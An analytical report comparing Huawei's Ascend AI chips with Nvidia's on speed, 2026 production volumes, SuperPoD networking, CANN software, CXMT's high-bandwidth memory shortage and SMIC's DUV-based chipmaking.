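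The 950 is slower than the 910C with 16-bit numbers, running at a little over 0.5 petaflops compared with about 0.8. The likely reason is that Huawei cut the silicon in each chip by about 40% to get more working chips from each wafer. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC, while the 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² and depends much more on SMIC. At 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, the yield formula gives 18% for the larger die and 35% for the smaller one. Huawei also added support for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the 910C lacks.

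How far Huawei trails Nvidia depends on the measure. With 8-bit numbers, Huawei's 950 is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950 with 8-bit numbers and 6.75 times as fast with 4-bit numbers, but it reads memory only twice as fast as the 950DT. Nvidia's peak speed has doubled every 1.43 years on average, so a 6.75-fold gap equals about 3.9 years of progress at that rate. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind.

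The gap is narrower per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, half that of the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so these ratios are rough. Still, for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as generating long answers, the 950DT may be reasonable value for a Chinese buyer who can't get a B300.

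### Huawei's faster roadmap

On 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang said the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the 2025 plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead. Wang also scheduled the Ascend 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029, according to DoNews' *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026).

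The new dates imply a smaller Nvidia lead in peak speed in 2027 than the roughly 17.5-fold advantage Epoch AI forecast. With 4-bit numbers, Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950, but just under nine times as fast as the 960DT, which doubles the 950's speed. That gap is still wider than the one between the B300 and the 950.

The 960DT will match the H100's performance with 8-bit numbers more than four years after the H100 appeared, but its memory bandwidth will exceed that of the B300, a chip from 2025. Huawei has raised its bandwidth target to 2.4 times that of the 950DT, up from twice in its 2025 plan.

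Epoch AI expected the Ascend 970 to be the first Huawei chip to come near Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200's release in late 2024. The 960PR might get there sooner. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that its 4-bit speed is double what was expected. If that means double the 4 petaflops in the 2025 plan, the 960PR would reach the 970's planned speed in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200's release.

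Launching the 960DT earlier may add very little to Huawei's total compute output, because the chip is twice as fast as the 950DT but also needs twice as much HBM. A fixed supply of HBM therefore yields the same amount of compute in either chip. Huawei also lists a 950DT with only 96 GB of memory, which has more compute per gigabyte than the other two chips. Customers would still benefit from the 960DT, because they would need half as many chips, and fewer links between them, for the same job.

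Huawei has some credibility on launch dates. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and had it in mass production by then. Nvidia has also had delays, and its largest Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028. But a launch date is weak evidence of production volume, and Peddie (2026) cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of Huawei's figures still need to be confirmed by a data sheet.

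Huawei aims to double its chips' computing speed with every yearly release. If it succeeds and Nvidia keeps to its historical doubling time of 1.43 years, Huawei will need about nine years to close a 6.75-fold gap. Nvidia is currently improving faster than its historical average, with Rubin having about 2.6 times the B300's 4-bit speed. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve only slowly, so Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's gains up to 2028 to come from putting more silicon into each package.

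### How much each company makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. It based Huawei's total on estimates of how much memory the company could get from each source and which chip could use it.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
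| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All Ascend | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

The 910C has no 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. This gives the 910C a higher score than the newer 950, but the comparison is generous to the 910C because an H100 doubles its speed when a model can use 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. That average is higher than the B300's 2.3 because the total includes some of the much faster Rubin chips. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips are on average 6.6 times as fast, so it produces 26 times as much compute. Huawei's compute output in 2026 is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia, it would still produce less than a sixth as much compute.

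The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. Huawei's 1.5 million chips could together read about 3.9 million terabytes per second. If all of Nvidia's chips were B300s, they could read about 47 million, or 12 times as much. The true figure is higher because some of them are Rubin chips, which have more bandwidth.

Other evidence supports the estimate of Huawei's volume. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in China in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total, an increase of more than 60%. That is a steep rise, but the 950DT was due to enter production in those months.

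The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch AI inferred from unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and calls highly speculative. In the estimate, about 80,000 of the 950DTs use only smuggled memory, and the 910Cs use some. An error in that amount wouldn't change the overall conclusion, because even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

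### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The chips in a data centre usually sit in groups, with a very fast network inside each group and a slower one between groups. Engineers call such a group a scale-up domain, Huawei calls it a SuperPoD, and other Chinese companies call it a "supernode". With a larger group, a model can spread over more chips before its data has to use the slower network.

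| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, one way (TB per second) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 2025 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | up to 4,096 | about 1.1 in the 2025 plan | from Q3 2027 |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 72 | 0.9 | now |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, several racks | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

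CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and delivers about 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s delivers roughly 160, so Huawei uses more than five times as many chips to get almost twice the speed. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's rack about matches CloudMatrix because only the Nvidia rack's speed doubles. Customers have still adopted the design, and Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full size, they would contain over 384,000 chips.

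Xu promised that the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for 2026. Nvidia then called that rack the NVL144 because it has 144 dies, but it holds 72 chips with two dies each. Huawei's system therefore uses 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power, so each Rubin chip is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT. The Atlas 950 also fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres of floor, whereas seven Nvidia racks would match its computing power.

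*华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reports that the Atlas 950 Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full design. In 2025 Xu described its successor, the Atlas 960, as having up to 15,488 chips, but in September 2026 Wang presented one with 4,096. Huawei may offer both sizes, since *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still refers to clusters of 15,488 chips.

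Huawei called the 4,096-chip version the industry's largest supernode, but its design for the Atlas 950 has twice as many chips. Google links 9,216 of its TPUs in one system, though with a different kind of network.

### Why location matters in a large system

Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, which means all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, to any other chip in the rack. CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, but at less than half the speed per chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so the Atlas 950 has several levels. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups.

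Chips in the same rack of the Atlas 950 have a short, fast connection, but chips in different groups communicate through several switches shared with thousands of other chips, and any of these switches can become congested. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip much more slowly.

A standard test of such a network is to divide the system in half and measure how much data can cross between the halves. For the Atlas 950 to be non-blocking, the 4,096 chips in one half would each have to send 1 terabyte per second to the other, about 4,100 terabytes per second in total. Huawei hasn't published the real figure, so outsiders can't tell whether distant chips communicate at half the advertised speed or a tenth of it.

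Nvidia's design also has a drawback, because links between racks are only one-ninth as fast as links within a rack. Programmers therefore assign the work that needs the most communication to chips in the same rack. Nvidia could build a multi-level network like Huawei's, but it has less reason to because 72 of its chips are fast enough to handle much of the heaviest work together.

Mixture-of-experts models are well suited to very large systems. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer to store and run. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny (Huawei says that 96% of them are two bytes long), so the time each message takes matters more than the capacity of the link. Huawei has worked on reducing this delay, and says the best round-trip time in the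 Atlas 960 is 2 microseconds.

Huawei's estimate of how much supernodes improve training is hard to reconcile with its figure for communication time. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary servers. He also cited a Huawei simulation in which 4,096-chip supernodes raised utilisation to 2.75 times that of eight-chip servers. But if communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. A 2.75-fold gain would require the chips in the ordinary cluster to spend at least 64% of their time waiting. Either communication takes far more than 40% of the time, or the simulation includes other improvements.

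### Power and failures

A bigger network needs more switches, cables and optical modules (devices that turn electrical signals into light and back). These parts use power, take up space and break down. If an optical module lasts a million hours on average, or more than a century, a system with 48,000 of them would still have one fail about every 21 hours.

According to Wang, Huawei replaced the optical modules that its 4,096-chip Atlas 960 would have needed with 5,500 larger units. These sit close to the chips, an arrangement called near-packaged optics, which saves energy because the signals travel a shorter distance through copper. Nvidia and others are also interested in building the optics into the same package as the switch chip, which performs even better. *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* (王, 2026) explains that operators usually can't then replace a faulty optical unit by itself,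 as they can with Huawei's arrangement.

Wang said the change saves more than 550 kilowatts per system, as much power as the chips in seven B300 racks draw. The saving shows how much electricity a large system can use to move data. Huawei says the system now runs twice as long between failures and is available 99.8% of the time, which leaves about 17 hours of downtime a year. With nearly nine times fewer optical parts, one might expect failures to fall by more than half, so other components probably cause many of them.

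### CUDA and CANN

CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, includes compilers, debugging tools and libraries of ready-made functions. Some libraries contain kernels, short programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers have tuned these kernels for every generation of Nvidia chip. Other libraries manage traffic between chips, so that a chip can calculate with one batch of data while the next is still arriving.

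Nvidia keeps improving CUDA partly because the leading AI companies use it. Their engineers push the hardware to its limits and find where it is slow. Nvidia can then fix the software or change the design of its next chip. A new competitor has to match the software without years of feedback from such demanding customers.

Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018. Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA and difficult to work with, and points to DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's own engineers. Weak software also means that comparisons of peak speed can understate Nvidia's lead. If Nvidia's chips run at 40% of their peak in real work and Huawei's at 25%, for example, a 6.75-fold gap in peak speed becomes a nearly 11-fold gap in practice.

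Part of the difficulty was in the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a long block of data at once. This is efficient when the data is regular, but programs written for Nvidia's chips divide a job into thousands of threads, each handling its own small piece of data. The Ascend 950 supports both methods, and Huawei used some of its reduced silicon area to add the second. The 950 can also fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes, whereas older chips fetched at least 512. A program that reads scattered 64-byte pieces of data used to waste seven-eighths of each fetch and now wastes half.

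Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN so that outside programmers can find and fix problems. Wang said in September 2026 that outsiders made up 61% of CANN's developers, a majority for the first time, and that more than 5,200 developers were active each month. He also said that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips, and that they can now install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website. These figures show that more people are using CANN, but not how fast it runs, and many of the models may be small.

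According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants Ascend to be able to run every AI model. CUDA already lets Nvidia's GPUs run nearly all of them, because developers usually write and test new models on those GPUs first.

Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies could help improve CANN, as American ones did with CUDA. The Chinese companies are short of compute, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of each chip, and US export controls push more of their work onto Ascend. They also publish more about their models than the leading American companies do, and may be more willing to tell Huawei what they need. Better software would attract more developers to Ascend, which would help Huawei learn about new model designs earlier.

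This process has barely begun, and Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Competition within China may slow it further, because tuning a model for Cambricon's or MetaX's software does not improve Huawei's CANN. Huawei's largest potential customers are also planning alternatives. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent run their own clouds and models, which gives them a reason to help design chips and servers for their own workloads, as Jiemian's *From chips to systems* points out.

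### Can better systems make up for weaker chips?

Huawei doesn't claim that its chips will match Nvidia's soon. Xu said in his 2025 keynote that mainland China would lag in manufacturing technology for "a relatively long time", so Huawei had to compete with new system designs. Much of the Chinese industry has reached the same conclusion. Almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 exhibited a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

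The argument for focusing on systems is that customers never use a chip alone. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data does no more work than a chip half as fast that never waits. Huawei has worked on communication networks for three decades, and keeping chips supplied with data requires the same skill. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems, and that good engineering could narrow the gap with Nvidia in real performance. It doesn't think the published evidence shows that the gap disappears, since Huawei has released few results from customers' everyday work.

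A strong system can help a Chinese company that already has plenty of Ascend chips train a better model. It does much less for China's total compute, because linking chips doesn't increase their number. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 full-size Atlas 950 systems. By Huawei's comparison, those systems would have the computing power of about 260 Rubin racks, or roughly 19,000 Nvidia chips. Wang said that Huawei's network could eventually join a million chips in one cluster, which is two-thirds of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

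Huawei looks stronger on sales. Xu said in late September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of the year put Nvidia ahead by about 100,000 chips, but Nvidia's shipments were falling quickly and Huawei may have overtaken it since. Overtaking Nvidia would be a commercial success, but weak evidence of chip quality, because US and Chinese rules both limit what Nvidia can sell in China.

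Sales abroad would be a better test, since foreign customers can usually buy from Nvidia. On the morning of Wang's speech, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described Huawei's ambition to compete globally. Four days later, Shilov reported that the company had shelved its worldwide rollout because it couldn't make enough chips for China. Huawei can sell its entire Ascend output in China, and memory is the component it finds hardest to get.

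## Memory: CXMT and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Huawei can finish only as many AI chips as it has memory for. Chinese companies have nearly used up the foreign memory they stockpiled in 2024, so Huawei's output increasingly depends on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a company in the eastern city of Hefei that made no memory before 2019.

### From a bankrupt company's patents to a 90% margin

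Hefei's city government and Zhu Yiming, the founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, set up CXMT in 2016 to make DRAM. The city provided most of the early money, and the Big Fund's second phase invested later. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which dominate DRAM, had no reason to license their technology to a new competitor. CXMT instead acquired a large archive of technical documents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and licensed Qimonda's patents from the Canadian company that had bought them. It also recruited engineers from foreign rivals, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing manufacturing secrets to CXMT.

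CXMT lost more than 30 billion yuan from 2022 to 2024, and few private investors would have kept funding it. Then AI data centres created a worldwide memory shortage. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), up 613% from a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Its gross margin was 89.5%. *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026) reports a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a loss of 5.3 billion in the same period of 2025.

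Most of CXMT's revenue growth came from higher prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached about $200 billion in the quarter, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%, according to 박 (2026), in *중 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. At a constant market share, a company's revenue would have grown 4.7-fold, but CXMT's grew 7.1-fold because its share rose from 5% to 9%. That made it the fourth-largest DRAM maker, behind Samsung with 38%, SK Hynix with 29% and Micron with 21%.

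CXMT listed on the STAR Market on 27 July 2026, during the boom. It sold shares at 8.66 yuan, and they opened at 49.50. That made it the most valuable company listed in mainland China, at 3.31 trillion yuan ($489 billion), according to *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm* (Liu, 2026). The offering was the STAR Market's largest ever, at up to 66.6 billion yuan, more than twice what CXMT had first planned to raise. CXMT's operations brought in far more than that, 255 billion yuan of cash in nine months, which is about three-quarters of the registered capital of Big Fund III.

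### Why stacking memory is hard

CXMT is much further behind in HBM than in ordinary DRAM. The recent generations of HBM, from slowest to fastest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from HBM3E. By July, Samsung was already expanding HBM4 sales and had sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E. CXMT was just starting on HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported small-scale production. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

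To make HBM, a manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into dies, and stacks eight or more of them, with tiny solder bumps connecting the copper in each die to the copper in the next. Dies this thin crack and warp easily, and one bad joint can ruin a stack of good dies. According to Epoch AI, US export controls cover the tools that fill the holes and some that etch them, but few of the tools for thinning, cutting and bonding.

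Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' sources. Other things being equal, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as much silicon for each working stack. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives unconfirmed yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps. Together these imply an overall yield of 21%, which is consistent with the low end of the range from Reuters' sources.

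A 70% yield in the later steps would mean that each die in an eight-die stack is attached successfully about 95.6% of the time, since 0.956 to the eighth power is about 0.70. At the same success rate, only 59% of twelve-die stacks would work. CXMT's first HBM3E has eight layers, and any remaining flaws in its process will lower yield more in taller stacks.

The price boom also gives CXMT a reason to make less HBM. A wafer used for HBM can't be used for ordinary DRAM, which CXMT already makes well and customers are buying at record prices. A purely commercial company might wait, but CXMT has some reason to go ahead, because its government shareholders may care more about supplying memory for Chinese AI chips and its HBM should sell for more than comparable foreign products.

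### The stockpile that hid the problem

Chinese chipmakers had enough memory in 2025 because they had bought it in advance. In the last few months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this went to Huawei. It estimates that Huawei used 122 million gigabytes in late 2024 and 2025, including memory lost to faulty packaging. Huawei's remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, after further packaging losses.

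Chinese factories can't yet replace a stockpile of that size. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller memory maker, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each. Those chips would hold 23 million gigabytes in total, a ninth of what the stockpile held.

Processor dies were easier to get than HBM. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, and SMIC was making more. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues already called HBM the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025).

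### Huawei's two kinds of memory

Huawei responded by building about half of its 2026 chips without HBM. The Ascend 950PR, which processes users' prompts, probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0, and a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory, but CXMT was already making LPDDR in large volumes at the start of the year.

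The 950PR reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform 625 operations on each byte to run at full 8-bit speed. When it processes a prompt, it performs about two operations on each byte of the model's weights for every token. A prompt of roughly 310 tokens is therefore enough for the chip to run at full speed, and many prompts are far longer. Of the two 950s, only the 950DT, which handles training and generates the answers, gets HBM.

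Even the 950DT comes in a version that suits CXMT's limits. Both versions have four HBM stacks and a rated bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, but one has 144 gigabytes of memory and the other has 96, probably because its stacks have eight dies instead of twelve. Each stack must therefore deliver 1 terabyte per second. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.82, so if CXMT's product performs like HBM3, a 950DT that uses it would fall short of its rated bandwidth.

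The shortage has made Huawei's chips much more expensive. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, a summary of a Bloomberg story, reports a rise of about 60% over the summer for Huawei's most powerful accelerator. The two reports cover different periods, and prices vary with contract terms, so both may be right. The price of the 950PR, which needs no HBM, rose by about a third between January and September, from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000.

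At $37,000, the 950DT is no longer good value even for work limited by memory. The B300 costs roughly $40,000 and offers almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI had found the two chips equal on this measure when it assumed the 950DT cost $20,000. Nvidia's prices are rising too, and *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) links those increases to memory costs as well. But Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay.

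High prices haven't deterred the largest customers. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in one data centre, according to TrendForce. That would be at least half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### How much compute Chinese memory can support

Epoch AI has modelled what Huawei could produce if it had only Chinese HBM. The model starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT uses for HBM. It then subtracts manufacturing losses, gives Huawei a share of the result, and divides that memory among the chips on Huawei's roadmap. It also adds output from XMC equal to a tenth of CXMT's, all of which goes to Huawei. A similar calculation for Nvidia starts from world HBM production.

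| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM's share of CXMT's wafers | 8.6% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | – | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | – | 9 times |
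| Nvidia's lead in total compute | about 200 times | – | about 100 times |

Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2026 depends heavily on how quickly CXMT expands and how long production takes. CXMT used only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Chips finished by December 2026 therefore depend on wafers started by about July, when CXMT would have reached roughly 20,000 a month if it grew steadily. If CXMT instead used 30,000 wafers a month all year and there were no delay, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be four times as large.

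Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute is its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte. For 2026 that is 73 × 2.7, or about 200, and for 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Memory is by far the larger of Huawei's two gaps in 2026. By 2028 the gaps are almost equal, because Nvidia's newer chips do so much more arithmetic with each gigabyte.

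The gap of about 200 times is much larger than the 26-fold gap between the two companies' actual output in 2026, because most of Huawei's chips don't use Chinese HBM. The 240,000 that do are worth about 120,000 H100s, or 14% of Huawei's total compute. The 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, contributes 43%. The 910C, which uses the old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, contributes 39%, and 950DTs with newly smuggled memory make up the rest. The 200-fold gap indicates how much of this year's production China could sustain from its own HBM factories. Without foreign memory, Huawei could still make the 950PR, so the actual gap would be between 26 and 200 times.

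Huawei trails Nvidia by less in total memory bandwidth than in arithmetic throughput. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's total bandwidth is 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. Bandwidth may be the more useful measure for a company that mostly serves finished models.

### An optimistic case for 2030

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030, and the share it uses for HBM could rise from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would increase its HBM wafer capacity about tenfold from the end of 2026. Other Chinese companies also plan to expand, and some estimates put China's total at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030.

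Epoch AI also tries a more generous figure of 2 million wafers a month, with 30% going to HBM. That would give China 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

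Zhang cites a more optimistic near-term forecast from TrendForce, which expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to rise 83% in 2026, to 5 million. But this doesn't show that CXMT will make more HBM, because chips that use LPDDR or stockpiled memory can raise the total for a year or two.

Evidence from CXMT suggests a slower start than Epoch AI estimated. If limited production of HBM3E began only in the last weeks of 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips for the year looks too high, unless CXMT was also making plenty of HBM3. The estimate for 2028 assumes better yields, and CXMT may improve quickly once it is making HBM in volume, as it did with ordinary DRAM. Huawei's share is also a guess because Cambricon and others are bidding for the same HBM stacks.

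Nvidia's plans are just as uncertain. In the model, Nvidia's 2028 chip, Rubin Ultra, has 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip had a terabyte, the same supply of memory would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte would shrink from 9 times to just over 2 times.

Huawei could save HBM in the same way, by putting less of it beside each processor. SMIC would then have to make more processor dies for every gigabyte of HBM.

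## Making advanced chips: SMIC, TSMC, Intel and lithography

SMIC makes most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 950, and unlike TSMC, Samsung and Intel, it has to work without EUV machines. Its densest process in mass production, N+3, has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser, while TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029.

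### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A short formula gives the finest lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.28 in practice. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the NA to 1.35. Their smallest half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, so the lines have to be at least about 80 nm apart. On a 7 nm-class chip, the finest wires are about 40 nm apart, and some parts of the transistors are closer still.

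A foundry with only DUV machines therefore builds a dense layer from several sparse patterns. The simplest way is to divide the lines between two masks. The foundry prints the first set of lines 80 nm apart and etches it into a hard layer underneath. It then coats the wafer with fresh light-sensitive film, returns it to the lithography machine, and prints the second set in the gaps. A second etch leaves lines 40 nm apart.

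For even finer features, foundries use self-aligned quadruple patterning. They print lines 120 nm apart, cover them with a thin film, and etch the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the two sides of each line. Then they remove the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original, 30 nm apart. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, which avoids most of the alignment problem, but the method produces only long parallel lines. The foundry needs more exposures to cut them into useful pieces, and each cut has to land on the right line. SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker with links to Huawei, obtained a patent in late 2023 for reaching 5 nm-class density this way, according to TrendForce.

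Each extra exposure reduces the number of wafers a machine can finish. ASML's current flagship immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour, but if a layer needs four exposures, it finishes at most 82. The foundry then has to buy four machines to match the output of one machine that exposes the layer once.

Alignment errors also add up. ASML's machine can place a pattern to within about 2.5 nm. Two exposures that each miss by that much, in unrelated directions, will typically be 3.5 nm apart, which is more than a sixth of a 20 nm gap between wires. Each additional exposure also requires another round of coating, etching and cleaning, which can damage the wafer. If 30 additional rounds each ruined 1% of the dies, 74% would survive (0.99³⁰), before counting any other defects.

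TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, in 2018, and DW considers SMIC's chips comparable to them. SMIC had people who knew how to do this, including Liang Mong Song, one of its two chief executives, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. But TSMC switched to EUV for its denser processes, so SMIC has no one to copy as it tries to make denser chips with DUV.

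Public estimates of SMIC's yield are old and poorly sourced. TrendForce relays a claim, attributed to institutional investors, that SMIC's 5 nm-class wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield as little as 33%. At those limits, each working SMIC die would cost about 3.6 times as much as TSMC's if TSMC got an 80% yield from the same design. The claim dates from before SMIC had finished developing the process, and it omits the die size, which is needed to interpret the yield. In October 2025, Caixin reported yields below 20% for complex AI chips at Chinese foundries, a more recent figure but just as hard to check.

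### How many wafers AI needs

SMIC could process 1.117 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3% of that capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That capacity equals about 496,000 wafers a month at the 300 mm size used for advanced chips. The total covers all of SMIC's processes, and the company doesn't publish a separate figure for 7 nm. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its 7 nm and 14 nm plants in Beijing.

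Huawei's AI chips take up little of SMIC's total capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two 400 mm² dies. At the 35% yield from the formula for random defects, a wafer has enough working dies for 31 chips, so Huawei would need about 2,900 wafers a month. At a 20% yield, it would need about 5,100. Either figure is around 1% of SMIC's capacity or less. Packaging losses would raise both.

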